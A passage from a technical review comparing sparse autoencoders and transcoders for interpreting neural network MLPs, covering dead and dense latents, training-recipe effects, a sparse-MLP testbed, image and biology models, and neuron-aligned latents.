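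The transcoder beat the neurons at each of the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, but the neurons also did well, with a reported mean AUC of 0.988. Shabalin and Piotrowski then took the best single unit for each phrase and looked at the web text on which it fired most strongly. That text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time for the transcoder and 0.0% of the time for the neurons.

These numbers slightly overstate the contrast. An AUC of 0.988 is in line with the layer-by-layer results for probes that use eight neurons, but the check on top examples used single neurons, which averaged between 0.854 and 0.891, depending on the layer. Single neurons were still far better than chance at detecting phrases that their strongest examples never contained.

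Suppose, for example, that a neuron has an activation of 2 on "social security", 1 on either word alone, and 9 on chess openings. If the samples contain no chess, a classifier with a threshold of 1.5 makes no mistakes and the AUC is 1, yet anyone who read the neuron's strongest examples would call it a chess neuron. Probing shows that a unit's activation carries information about a concept within a chosen set of texts, but a person interpreting the unit needs to know whether it stands for that concept, which probing does not show.

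Chanin found a related weakness on synthetic data with known features. Probes using 16 latents detected individual features with over 99% accuracy for nearly every trained SAE, even though the average similarity between an SAE's decoder vectors and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Because the probe sets its own threshold, it does not penalise a latent for firing too often. SAEs with better decoder vectors tended to score higher, but probing could not distinguish between the good ones.

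The clearest evidence comes from two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B. One used plain TopK, and the other used a Matryoshka objective, which also trains smaller sections of the dictionary to reconstruct the MLP's output on their own. Their AUCs were about the same, but the top example contained the phrase for 2.6% of the latents chosen from the plain transcoder and 21.7% of those chosen from the Matryoshka transcoder. The figure was 0.6% for neurons in the same model and 20.1% for neurons in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which divides its MLPs into many small experts.

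Shabalin and Piotrowski did not run the phrase test on SAEs. That would be a useful next step, because the test favors latents for specific concepts and checks what they respond to most strongly. The SAE and the transcoder would need the same training recipe, since changing the recipe alone raised the match rate eightfold in Qwen.

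## Latents that never fire and latents that fire too often

The training recipe also affects how often each latent fires. Average interpretability scores leave out dead latents, which never fire, and give no extra weight to dense ones, which fire too often, so they provide little information about either.

If only 165,000 of a dictionary's 262,000 latents ever fire, it is in effect a dictionary of 165,000 latents. Comparing an SAE with a transcoder of the same nominal width may therefore be unfair if one has more dead latents than the other.

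Dense latents are hard to describe. If a latent fires on every second word, a reader has to find something that half of ordinary English has in common. Dense latents also leave fewer places for other latents. When k is 32, ten latents that each fire on half of all tokens take up, on average, 5 of the 32 places available per token.

### How the sample changes the count

Suppose a latent fires on each token with probability p, independently of the other tokens. The probability that it never fires in n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If a latent fires on average once per million tokens and the sample has 200,000 tokens, pn is 0.2, and the latent has an 82% chance of looking dead.

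| True firing rate | Looks dead on 200,000 tokens | On 2 million | On 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 14% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 1 million | 82% | 14% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 million | 98% | 82% | 37% |

Researchers have used all three sample sizes. Shabalin and Piotrowski used about 200,000 tokens for one count and 2 million for another, while Quirke and colleagues measured firing rates over 10 million. In real text, a latent's firings come in clusters. A latent for a chess opening may fire fifty times in one article and then not again for millions of tokens, so rare latents are mistaken for dead ones even more often than the table suggests.

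The number of dead units also depends on width and sparsity. In Korznikov and colleagues' sparse language model, 3.5% of neurons were dead when each layer had 8,192 neurons and 8 were active per token. Doubling the width to 16,384 raised the share to 22.9%, and allowing 16 active neurons at that width lowered it to 15.7%. These neurons died even though training gave rarely active neurons new random weights every 1,000 steps.

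### A direct comparison of firing rates

Paulo and colleagues plotted the firing rates of latents in their SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders. They write in the caption that both kinds of transcoder had fewer latents that fire often and more that fire rarely than the SAEs did. In the main text, however, they write that the plots show no significant differences, and they conclude that SAEs and skip transcoders are "similar on a mechanistic level".

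Both statements can be true if the distributions mostly overlap and differ only at the ends. The caption is more useful here because dead and dense latents are at the ends. Paulo and colleagues give no counts or statistical test, so the plots are evidence for the direction of the difference but not its size. The conclusion about mechanism doesn't follow in any case, because the latents in two dictionaries can have the same distribution of firing rates and still fire on entirely different text.

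A transcoder has more low-density latents, so more of its latents will probably look dead on a small sample. Paulo and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because methods exist for removing low-density latents, whereas they knew of none for high-density ones.

The shift towards lower firing rates might also explain a little of the transcoders' lead in interpretability. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. It reports that in automated scoring of residual SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, latents that fired more often were slightly less interpretable. This effect is probably too small to account for the 11-point gaps in fuzzing that Paulo and colleagues measured in the Pythia models.

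### Live latents in public transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski counted how many latents in several public sets of transcoders fired at least once on web text. They looked at one layer per model, about two thirds of the way through.

| Transcoders | Latents per layer | L0 | Share alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3 1B to 27B | 262,000 | 41–154 | 63–81% |
| Qwen 3 set, 1.7B to 14B | 164,000 | 19–56 | 85–99% |
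| Llama 3.1 8B set | 32,000 or 131,000 | 52–53 | 97–99% |

Some of the variation in the share of latents that are alive is correlated with L0. For Gemma 3 1B, the share was 74% in the transcoder with an L0 of 45 and 81% in the one with an L0 of 148. For Gemma 3 4B, it was 67% at an L0 of 47 and 76% at 154. The share also rose with L0 in the Qwen set, but model size increased along with L0 there.

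The widest dictionaries had the most dead latents, but width alone does not explain the dead latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own 262,000-latent transcoder on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, with k = 64, and about 259,000 of its latents were alive. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoder with an L0 of 47 had 175,000 live latents.

### How the training recipe changes the count

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained TopK transcoders for this layer in two codebases, their main one and an alternative, using the same training text, widths and k (64) in both. They then counted the latents that fired at least once in about 200,000 tokens.

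| Width | Alive, main codebase | Alive, alternative codebase |
|---|---|---|
| 262,000 | 259,000 | 83,000 |
| 524,000 | – | 100,000 |
| About 1 million | 895,000 | 111,000 |

The small sample cannot explain this gap, since it was the same size for both. With 64 of a million latents active per token, the average latent fires about 12 times in 200,000 tokens. If the firings were spread evenly, almost every latent would fire at least once. In the alternative codebase, all the firings came from a ninth of the latents.

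Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the cause may be how each codebase initializes the encoder. The main codebase draws each weight at random between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the width of the MLP's input. Every encoder vector therefore starts with a length of about 0.58, however many latents there are. The alternative codebase uses the range from −1/√M to 1/√M, where M is the number of latents, so encoder vectors start shorter when there are more latents. For Gemma 3 4B, d is 2,560, so with a million latents the vectors start about one-twentieth as long as in the main codebase.

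Under TopK, latents that start with short vectors can plausibly stay short. A latent learns only from tokens on which it is among the k most active. Once other latents have grown, a latent whose vectors are still very short will rarely be in the top k, so it will rarely get a gradient that could make it grow. In JumpReLU training, Shabalin and Piotrowski blame the combination of short starting vectors and the sparsity penalty. In their JumpReLU transcoder with a million latents, 66% of the latents that did not match a single neuron ended up with decoder vectors shorter than 0.1, so they would add very little to the output even if they fired.

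Initialization is probably not the only cause of dead latents. A JumpReLU transcoder that started with the longer encoder vectors still had some. The main codebase also begins training with k = 256 and lowers it gradually, so that more latents can be trained early on. Initializing the encoder vectors along the directions of the model's neurons also reduced the number of dead latents, mostly when k was below 64.

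A dictionary with more live latents isn't necessarily better. In the main codebase's transcoders with 262,000 latents, the latents that didn't match a neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions. Unrelated directions in a 2,560-dimensional space have a similarity close to zero, so many of these latents still pointed partly in their starting directions. The recipe keeps nearly all latents firing, but some may be firing on largely random directions.

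SAEs and transcoders are usually initialized differently, which may also matter. The gradient for an encoder vector passes through the decoder, so if a transcoder's decoder starts at zero, the encoder doesn't change until the decoder is no longer zero. Quirke and colleagues, who started their transcoders this way, also set the encoder biases so that the average input gave every latent a value of zero before TopK. This makes latents that point along the average input less likely to fire on nearly every token and keep other latents out of the top k. McDougall and colleagues describe only the usual SAE initialization, although their collection also includes transcoders.

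The training recipe alone can change the number of live latents eightfold, so a difference in dead latents between one project's SAEs and another's transcoders is almost no evidence about the effect of the training target. Even within one codebase, the two methods may differ because of how they are initialized. A fair comparison would match the number of live latents as well as the nominal width, and count live latents on the same sample of at least 10 million tokens.

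No one seems to have published a count of dead latents for SAEs and transcoders trained with matched settings. Quirke and colleagues came closest by plotting dead latents during training for both methods at four values of k, but they did not quantify the comparison and noted only that some dictionaries had many dead latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two MLP-output SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B as their transcoders, with similar settings, but did not report how many of the SAEs' latents were live. Counting them would be an easy first step.

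### What dense latents do in an SAE

At the other extreme, dense latents may not be a fault. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tested whether they come from the training procedure or from the model's activations. The researchers trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents spanned. They removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, which produced very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE had many dense latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

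This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the activations, but weaker evidence that the model uses those directions, because an SAE also has to reconstruct any large signal that later layers ignore.

The researchers then sorted dense latents in the public Gemma Scope SAEs into six classes, using automatic tests.

| Class | What the latent tracks | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
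| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | Whichever topic is active in the current text | More than 75% of changes under steering go the expected way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next-token scores | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector lies in the 10 weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter |
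| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 for predicting when the latent fires |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The classes appear at different depths. Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are most common before layer 10, context-binding latents are mainly in the middle layers, and dense alphabet latents appear only at the end. In the last layer, 21 dense alphabet latents made up 20% of all dense latents, which implies about 105 dense latents in a dictionary of 16,384. Each dense latent fires on more than a tenth of tokens, so together they contribute at least 10 active latents per token on average.

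Nullspace latents have the clearest function. Removing one pair of them lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, making the model more certain about the next token. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held the scale of the final normalisation fixed. The latents probably work by adding a large vector in nullspace directions, which makes the residual stream longer, so normalisation shrinks everything else. It would be very hard to work this out from a list of excerpts, and such a latent would probably score poorly on the usual interpretability tests.

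Context-binding latents are harder to interpret. One pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model with pairs like this and had a language model judge which latent's examples the generated text resembled. For the 11 best pairs, the judge's answer was uncertain for 2% to 5% of texts when the examples came from the same context, but for about 53% to 80% when they came from other contexts. These results fit the idea that a latent's meaning depends on the text, although the researchers could not rule out that each latent has a single abstract meaning that is hard to put into words.

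The six classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents. The researchers think some of the others may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, so the paper's title overstates the evidence.

McDougall and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained their SAEs with an extra penalty on latents that fire too often. With a strong version of this penalty, no latent in their residual SAEs fired on more than 10% of about 51 million tokens. If dense latents reflect real signals in the residual stream, those signals are still there, and the SAE has to spread them over many less frequent latents or leave them out of its reconstruction.

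Quirke and colleagues found that the most frequent latent in a binary skip transcoder for SmolLM2-135M fired on more than half of all tokens, while no latent in the ordinary version fired on more than 10%. They suspect that information carried by weak activations in the ordinary version had moved into very frequent latents in the binary one. Preventing weak activations, which are hard to interpret, may therefore produce very frequent latents that are also hard to interpret.

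### Dense latents in transcoders

The taxonomy covers only residual SAEs, and no comparable survey of transcoders seems to exist. Transcoders might need fewer dense latents for position signals and the largest principal component. A residual SAE has to reconstruct these because they make up much of the residual stream, but a transcoder needs them only where they affect the MLP's output. This reasoning is weaker for alphabet and nullspace latents, since a late MLP may write those signals itself.

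Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder latents in Gemma 3 4B that track position. Each fires mostly around a certain number of characters into a line, whereas the position latents in the SAEs grow stronger or weaker with distance.

A skip path could take over some of the work of dense latents. In the SAEs, dense latents tended to come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder vectors and nearly opposite decoder vectors. Suppose that one latent in a transcoder detects u and writes v, while the other detects −u and writes −v. If s is the dot product of u with the input x, and we ignore biases and thresholds, the pair writes

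v ReLU(s) − v ReLU(−s) = vs.

This is a linear function of the input, so adding the matrix vuᵀ to Wskip produces the same output without any latents. That would free one of the k places on almost every token.

McDougall and colleagues found that skip paths reduced reconstruction error at a given L0. They suggest this is because transcoders no longer need latents for the linear part of the MLP. That fits this calculation, but the improvement could come from the skip path handling linear behaviour that sparse latents had been approximating. Their plots of firing rates cover only residual SAEs, so they do not show whether the skip path reduced the number of dense latents.

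The density plots by Paulo and colleagues are more direct evidence. According to their caption, plain and skip transcoders had similar firing rates, and both had fewer dense latents than the SAEs. If the skip path caused most of the reduction, the skip transcoders should have had clearly fewer dense latents than the plain ones. The reduction therefore seems to come mainly from replacing the SAE with a transcoder. But those SAEs were trained on MLP outputs, so we again can't tell whether the difference comes from predicting the MLP's function or from reading activations at a different location.

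## Experiments in which only the training target differs

Differences in training recipes could explain many of the gaps between SAEs and transcoders, since the recipe alone can change the number of live latents eightfold. A clean test uses the same architecture, width, sparsity, data, initialization and learning-rate schedule for both methods, and changes only the encoder's input and the decoder's target. Two studies come close to this. Both compare transcoders with MLP-output SAEs, so even the decoder's target is the same. Identical settings rule out most other explanations for a gap, but they can still favour one method, because a learning rate that suits an SAE may not suit a transcoder.

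### A language model with known units

Normally nobody knows which units a dictionary ought to find. Korznikov and colleagues got around this by training a small transformer whose MLPs are sparse by design. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons and computes

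MLP(x) = Vout TopK(ReLU(Vin x))

with K = 8, so only the eight most active neurons on each token add anything to the output. Every neuron has an input vector, a row of Vin that decides when it fires, and an output vector, a column of Vout that it writes. These have the same roles as a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. The MLP's output is always a weighted sum of eight known vectors, and a perfect dictionary of 8,192 latents would have one latent for each neuron.

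The test is informative only if these neurons are meaningful units, so Korznikov and colleagues ran automated interpretability scoring on 100 random neurons, with GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and judge. Half of the 20 test passages for each neuron activated it, so chance accuracy was 50%.

| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 8 of 8,192 neurons active | 86.6% | 82–91% |
| Dense, same width | 66.7% | 61–72% |
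| Dense, same validation loss | 60.5% | 55–65% |

The sparse model scored higher than the dense model of equal width, which suggests that sparsity made most of the difference, rather than the number of neurons. Even transformers with random weights can get high scores of this kind, but the dense models were trained on the same stories as the sparse model and scored much lower.

Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises, or the moral at the end of a story. Small groups of neurons were enough to produce individual predictions. After the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. It kept 95% of that probability with all but 11 of its roughly 41,000 neurons switched off. Switching off only those 11 cut the probability to a fifth of its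 original value. The same search on 15 more prompts found groups of at most 50 neurons that kept at least 95% of the probability for 14 of them, with a median size of 12 neurons.

### Measuring how many units a dictionary finds

To compare a dictionary with the true neurons, Korznikov and colleagues used mean-max cosine similarity (MMCS). If u₁ to u_N are the true vectors and r₁ to r_D are the learned ones, then

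MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ).

To compute MMCS, we find the learned vector closest in direction to each true vector, then average the cosines of the angles between these pairs. Suppose the true vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary has learned r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8).

| True vector | Cosine with r₁ | Cosine with r₂ | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
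| (0, 1) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The MMCS is (1.0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. If the dictionary had merged the two neurons and both learned vectors pointed along (0.71, 0.71), each best match would have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and the MMCS would also be 0.71.

A dictionary that recovered none of the true vectors would still score well above zero, because each true vector is matched with the most similar of thousands of learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues don't give a chance level, but we can estimate it. Among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions, the closest to any given vector will have a cosine of about 0.24 with it.

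MMCS also lets one learned vector be the best match for several neurons, and it weights all neurons equally, regardless of how often they fire.

### The transcoder recovered more of the true vectors

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the MLP in the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and k = 8 to match the true width and sparsity. The transcoder's normalised squared error was 0.010 and the SAE's was 0.038. The MMCS between decoder vectors and the neurons' true output vectors was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The chance level is 0.24, so the transcoder covered about 62% of the distance from chance to a perfect match and the SAE about 30%.

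They then repeated the test with other values of k, with Matryoshka training, and with BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch instead of the number on each token. They trained each dictionary three times.

| Setting | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Output vectors, transcoder | Output vectors, SAE | Input vectors, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
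| TopK, k = 8 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.564 |
| TopK, k = 4 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.493 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.593 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.564 |
| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.422 |

The transcoder had lower error and a better match in every setting. Its similarity to the true output vectors was always at least 1.5 times the SAE's, and the similarities varied by no more than about 0.0002 between training runs, so random variation in training the dictionaries can't explain the gap. But all the runs used the same small model, so they don't show how much the result would vary between models.

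The transcoder's lower error doesn't explain its better recovery either. The transcoder with k = 4 and the SAE with k = 16 had nearly equal errors (0.024 and 0.025), but the transcoder's output vectors had a similarity of 0.661 to the true ones, compared with 0.469 for the SAE's.

The last column has no SAE counterpart because an SAE trained on the MLP's output has encoder vectors in the output space, which can't be meaningfully compared with the neurons' input vectors. Korznikov and colleagues compared them with the true output vectors and got 0.410 at k = 8. This figure and the transcoder's 0.564 don't show which encoder is better, because they measure similarity to different vectors.

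### Does the testbed favour the transcoder?

A neuron in this model takes the dot product of its input vector with x and fires if the result is positive and among the eight largest. A transcoder latent works almost exactly the same way. A transcoder with Vin copied into its encoder and Vout into its decoder would reproduce the MLP. The experiment therefore tests which method is better at finding units that already have the form of transcoder latents. We don't know whether the features of an ordinary language model have this form, and some may not. For example, a single transcoder latent can't detect that two inputs have opposite signs, but an MLP-output SAE can have a latent for this.

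Korznikov and colleagues reply that the testbed also meets the SAE's assumption exactly. Every output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed set of 8,192, and the SAE could learn those vectors as its decoder. They add that the transcoder kept its lead with k = 4, k = 16, BatchTopK and Matryoshka training, even though its rule for choosing active latents no longer matches the MLP's in those cases.

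The point about the SAE's assumption is correct for the decoder, but the encoder has to work out from the output alone which eight neurons fired. Suppose the output vectors are random directions of length 1, seven neurons fire with strength 1, and an eighth fires with strength 0.3. An encoder vector that points along the eighth neuron's output vector will give a reading of about 0.3. But 8,192 vectors can't all be perpendicular in 256 dimensions, so the silent neurons' vectors also overlap with the output. Their readings have a standard deviation of about 0.17, and nearly 300 of them will exceed 0.3. TopK will almost certainly select one of these instead of the eighth neuron. A transcoder with the right input vectors would select all eight correctly.

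A better choice of encoder vectors could reduce this interference, but O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-step encoder can't always recover the right code. So the SAE may learn decoder vectors that its encoder can use in place of the true ones. If so, its poor recovery is a real weakness of simple encoders that read the MLP's output, but it doesn't show that reconstruction is a worse objective than prediction.

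The variants change how many latents fire on a token, but each transcoder latent still depends on one linear projection of the input, as each true neuron does. To test whether the transcoder's advantage extends to other kinds of unit, we could use a sparse model with gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two projections of the input together.

The transcoder's nearly fourfold advantage in error seems to depend on the testbed's MLP being one that a transcoder can imitate almost exactly. In Pythia-160M, an ordinary model, the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues trained reconstructed the MLP's output at least as well as their plain transcoders did.

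The test also lacked an SAE trained on the MLP's input, so it can't show whether the transcoder's advantage comes from predicting the MLP's output or from reading its input. Training one would take little compute on a model this small. Its encoder vectors would be in the same space as the neurons' input vectors, so we could compare them directly with the true ones and set the result against the transcoder's 0.564. We could then keep the SAE's encoder fixed, fit a new decoder to the MLP's output, and measure how well that decoder recovers the true output vectors. If this hybrid did about as well as the transcoder, reading the MLP's input would explain most of the advantage.

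### Close imitation with partial recovery

The transcoder imitated the MLP with an error of about 1%, but its vectors were far from the true ones, with cosines of 0.709 and 0.564 (angles of about 45 and 56 degrees). In principle, it could have matched every neuron exactly.

It may have learned the common neurons well and missed the rare ones. If 62% of neurons had a perfect match and the rest had a match no better than chance, the average would also be about 0.71. The error would stay low because rare neurons contribute little to it. Neurons that never fire make up 3.5% of the total, so they can explain only a small part of the shortfall.

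The other possibility is that the transcoder found a different set of units that add up to nearly the same output. Korznikov and colleagues give an example, an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons that they trained to imitate the same layer. It had only an eighth as many neurons as the original layer, so it had to mix the original neurons, and about 150 of them accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined parts of the body, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. The dense MLP's error of 0.078 was much worse than the transcoder's, but still low for a network with such different units.

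If the transcoder missed only neurons that rarely fire, most of what it does on a typical token would be faithful to the model. But if its latents are all about 45 degrees away from the nearest neuron, few of them correspond to a single neuron. Plotting each neuron's similarity to its closest latent against its firing rate would show which explanation is closer to the truth. Until then, the claim by Korznikov and colleagues that a transcoder "cannot resort to" unfaithful solutions seems too strong.

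Recovering true vectors also doesn't guarantee that latents are easy to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues scored the model's neurons for interpretability but not the latents of the SAE or the transcoder. Latents closer to interpretable neurons may not be more interpretable themselves, because an interpretability score depends on when a latent fires, while similarity to output vectors measures what it writes. MMCS also matches input and output vectors separately, so a latent could write almost exactly what one neuron writes but fire in the contexts of another, and the mismatch would not lower the score for its output vector.

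We know when every neuron in this model fires, so a more direct test would be to find, for each neuron, the latent whose activity on real text matches it best. This would treat SAEs and transcoders equally, since it doesn't matter which space an encoder reads from. Running the automated scoring on both sets of latents would also show whether better recovery of the neurons goes with better interpretability.

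### An image generator

The other matched comparison comes from *DifFRACT*, which studies the image generator FLUX.1. This model turns noise into a picture over several steps, four in the version used for the comparison. In its first 19 blocks, image and text tokens have separate MLPs. The researchers studied both MLPs in an early, a middle and a late block, which gives six configurations. For each configuration, they trained three SAEs and three transcoders with different L1 penalties. All of them had the same architecture and training setup, including an extra encoder input that indicates how far the generation has progressed.

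The shared recipe probably suits SAEs better than transcoders, because it initializes each encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Even so, at equal L0 the transcoders' error was about the same as the SAEs' or modestly lower in all six configurations. This is much closer to the result in Pythia-160M than to the fourfold gap in the sparse language model.

The comparison covers only sparsity and error. An appendix describes what some latents respond to, but it compares early, middle and late transcoders and includes no SAE latents.

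| Block | Text latents | Image latents |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Phrases such as "crochet teddy bear" | Vertical edges, red regions |
| Middle | Personal names, quantities | Cat eyes, hands holding objects, reflections |
| Late | Mostly the marker that ends a prompt | Tables and floors, city scenes |

These examples show that an image model's transcoders can have recognisable latents, but not how common such latents are. The researchers picked 256 of the 49,152 latents in each transcoder for display, using a formula that favoured latents with unusually strong peaks and filtered out very rare ones. They looked at the five prompts that activated each latent most strongly. A random sample would probably contain fewer recognisable latents, and we can't say how an SAE's latents would look if they were selected the same way.

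*DifFRACT* also tested whether the connections between transcoder latents help with steering. The model tends to draw stop signs and ladybugs in red even when the prompt asks for another colour. To correct this, the researchers suppressed a latent for red together with three others. They chose those three either by tracing connections or by finding latents that tend to fire together with the red one.

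| How they chose the other three latents | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Traced connections | 82.1% | 13.8% |
| Firing at the same time | 76.7% | 21.7% |

The difference in colour was not statistically significant. A person who didn't know which method had produced each image judged that more objects were destroyed when the latents came from co-firing, but a vision-language model's judgments showed a smaller, non-significant difference. All the latents came from transcoders, so these results are evidence about the value of traced connections, not about whether transcoder latents are clearer than SAE latents.

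### Cells, vision, proteins and speech

A few studies apply one of the two methods to other kinds of data. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, trained transcoders on a model that reads a cell as a list of its genes, ordered by how active they are. They counted 7 of 20 randomly chosen live latents from layer 12 as interpretable because each of the 7 fired consistently on a particular gene or gene family. With so few latents, the 95% interval for the interpretable share is about 18% to 57%.

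The model is a version of Pythia-410M with further training on biological data, but this 35% can't be compared directly with the 82% that Dunefsky and colleagues found for their transcoder on the original Pythia-410M, because their rater accepted any recognisable pattern. Hosokawa and colleagues rejected latents for patterns such as a "2" at the end of a gene's name, which would probably have passed in the earlier study. Without an SAE judged by the same standard, we can't tell from the 35% whether a transcoder was the better choice for this model.

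In vision, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained transcoders with 49,152 latents per layer on the image models CLIP and DINO. It allowed 1,024 latents to be active at once (k = 1,024), although the MLP inputs and outputs have only 768 dimensions. This puts much less pressure on the transcoders to find a few meaningful directions than k = 32 would. The latents might still be interpretable, but results from sparser language-model transcoders may not apply to them.

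Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders on CLIP and scored how much each layer contributes to the model's final representation. Keeping only the four most important of the 12 layers was enough to recover the original classification accuracy. This is a different sense of interpretability from knowing what individual latents respond to, though the scores can be useful without that knowledge.

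*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) found circuits in the protein model ESM2 that used far less than 1% of the latents and kept up to 79% of the model's accuracy. Some of these circuits corresponded to known structural and functional patterns in proteins.

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the speech models Whisper and HuBERT and found latents for sounds such as laughter and whispering. They had to remove 19% to 27% of the latents to erase a concept, so even a concept with a recognisable latent may be spread over many others. Training transcoders on the same models would show whether their latents spread concepts less widely. The two kinds of latent could also be compared on recordings labelled for laughter or whispering, without relying on a language model's explanations.

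## Comparison with the model's own neurons and across training runs

Unlike the sparse model trained on children's stories, an ordinary language model doesn't come with a list of its true units. Researchers can still check a latent without reading any examples, by testing whether its weights match something in the MLP or by repeating the training with another random seed to see whether the latent reappears. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran both checks on transcoders and concluded that the latents that pass are mostly copies of single neurons.

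### Latents that match one neuron

The models they studied have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two projections of the input. If g and u are the dot products of the input with the neuron's two input vectors, Wgate and Wup, its activation is

a = σ(g)u.

The activation a is usually large only when g is large and positive, but u can have either sign. For large g, σ(g) is close to g, so the gradient of a with respect to the input is roughly u·Wgate + g·Wup. When g and u are similar in size, the gradient points along Wup + Wgate if u is positive and along Wup − Wgate if u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, with different encoder vectors and opposite decoder vectors. The 10,240 neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 units.

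A latent is neuron-aligned if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 (0.7 in some analyses) with those of the same neuron. Such a match can't arise by chance, because among 20,480 random directions in a 2,560-dimensional space, the closest to any given vector would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with it. In most transcoders, the neuron-aligned latents form a visible cluster, although the best cut-off for separating them from the other latents varies between 0.6 and 0.9.

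The table covers 7 of the 13 open transcoders for which Shabalin and Piotrowski report averages over layers. The first two columns of figures use a cut-off of 0.6 at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The last column uses a cut-off of 0.7 and averages over the second half of the layers.

| Model | Share of latents, 0.6 | Share of activations, 0.6 | Share of activations, 0.7 |
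|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.0% | 56.1% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |

Neuron-aligned latents are a minority of every dictionary, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other latents. At the looser cut-off, they account for about half or more of the activations in nearly all the transcoders. At the stricter cut-off, their share ranges from 14% to 59% and reaches half in 7 of the 13. They are usually less common in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations at the stricter cut-off is 22% in the first half of the model and 53% in the second.

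A latent whose weights are similar to a neuron's usually behaves like that neuron, but only if both the encoders and the decoders match. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled 301 latent-neuron pairs from Gemma 3 4B in which the decoders were very similar and the encoders varied. The neuron's activation predicted whether the latent would fire with a median AUC of 0.977, but it predicted poorly for most pairs whose encoders had a cosine similarity below 0.7. In one late layer, the typical matched latent fired about a third as often as its neuron, even when they counted the neuron as active only if it was among the 32 strongest.

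### Matching the MLP's local linear map

The second comparison with the MLP uses its Jacobian, the matrix that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. A transcoder has a Jacobian too, and each active latent adds one simple matrix to it. If dᵢ is a latent's decoder vector and eᵢ is its encoder vector, then

J(x) = Σ dᵢeᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over the latents active on x. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each Jacobian as one long vector and computed the cosine between the transcoder's and the MLP's.

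In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for its neuron-aligned latents alone, and about 0.05 for all its other latents together. The MLP's own most active neurons did better than the transcoder. When the researchers kept as many neurons as the transcoder had active latents, alignment in late layers was 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

The definition of neuron alignment does not guarantee this result. Suppose two neurons are active, with perpendicular input vectors w₁ and w₂ and perpendicular output vectors v₁ and v₂, all of length 1. The MLP's Jacobian is then v₁w₁ᵀ + v₂w₂ᵀ. A latent that copies the first neuron has a cosine of 0.71 with this Jacobian, and so does a latent that reads (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and writes (v₁ + v₂)/√2. Latents that combine neurons could therefore pass the test, but in these transcoders most of them don't.

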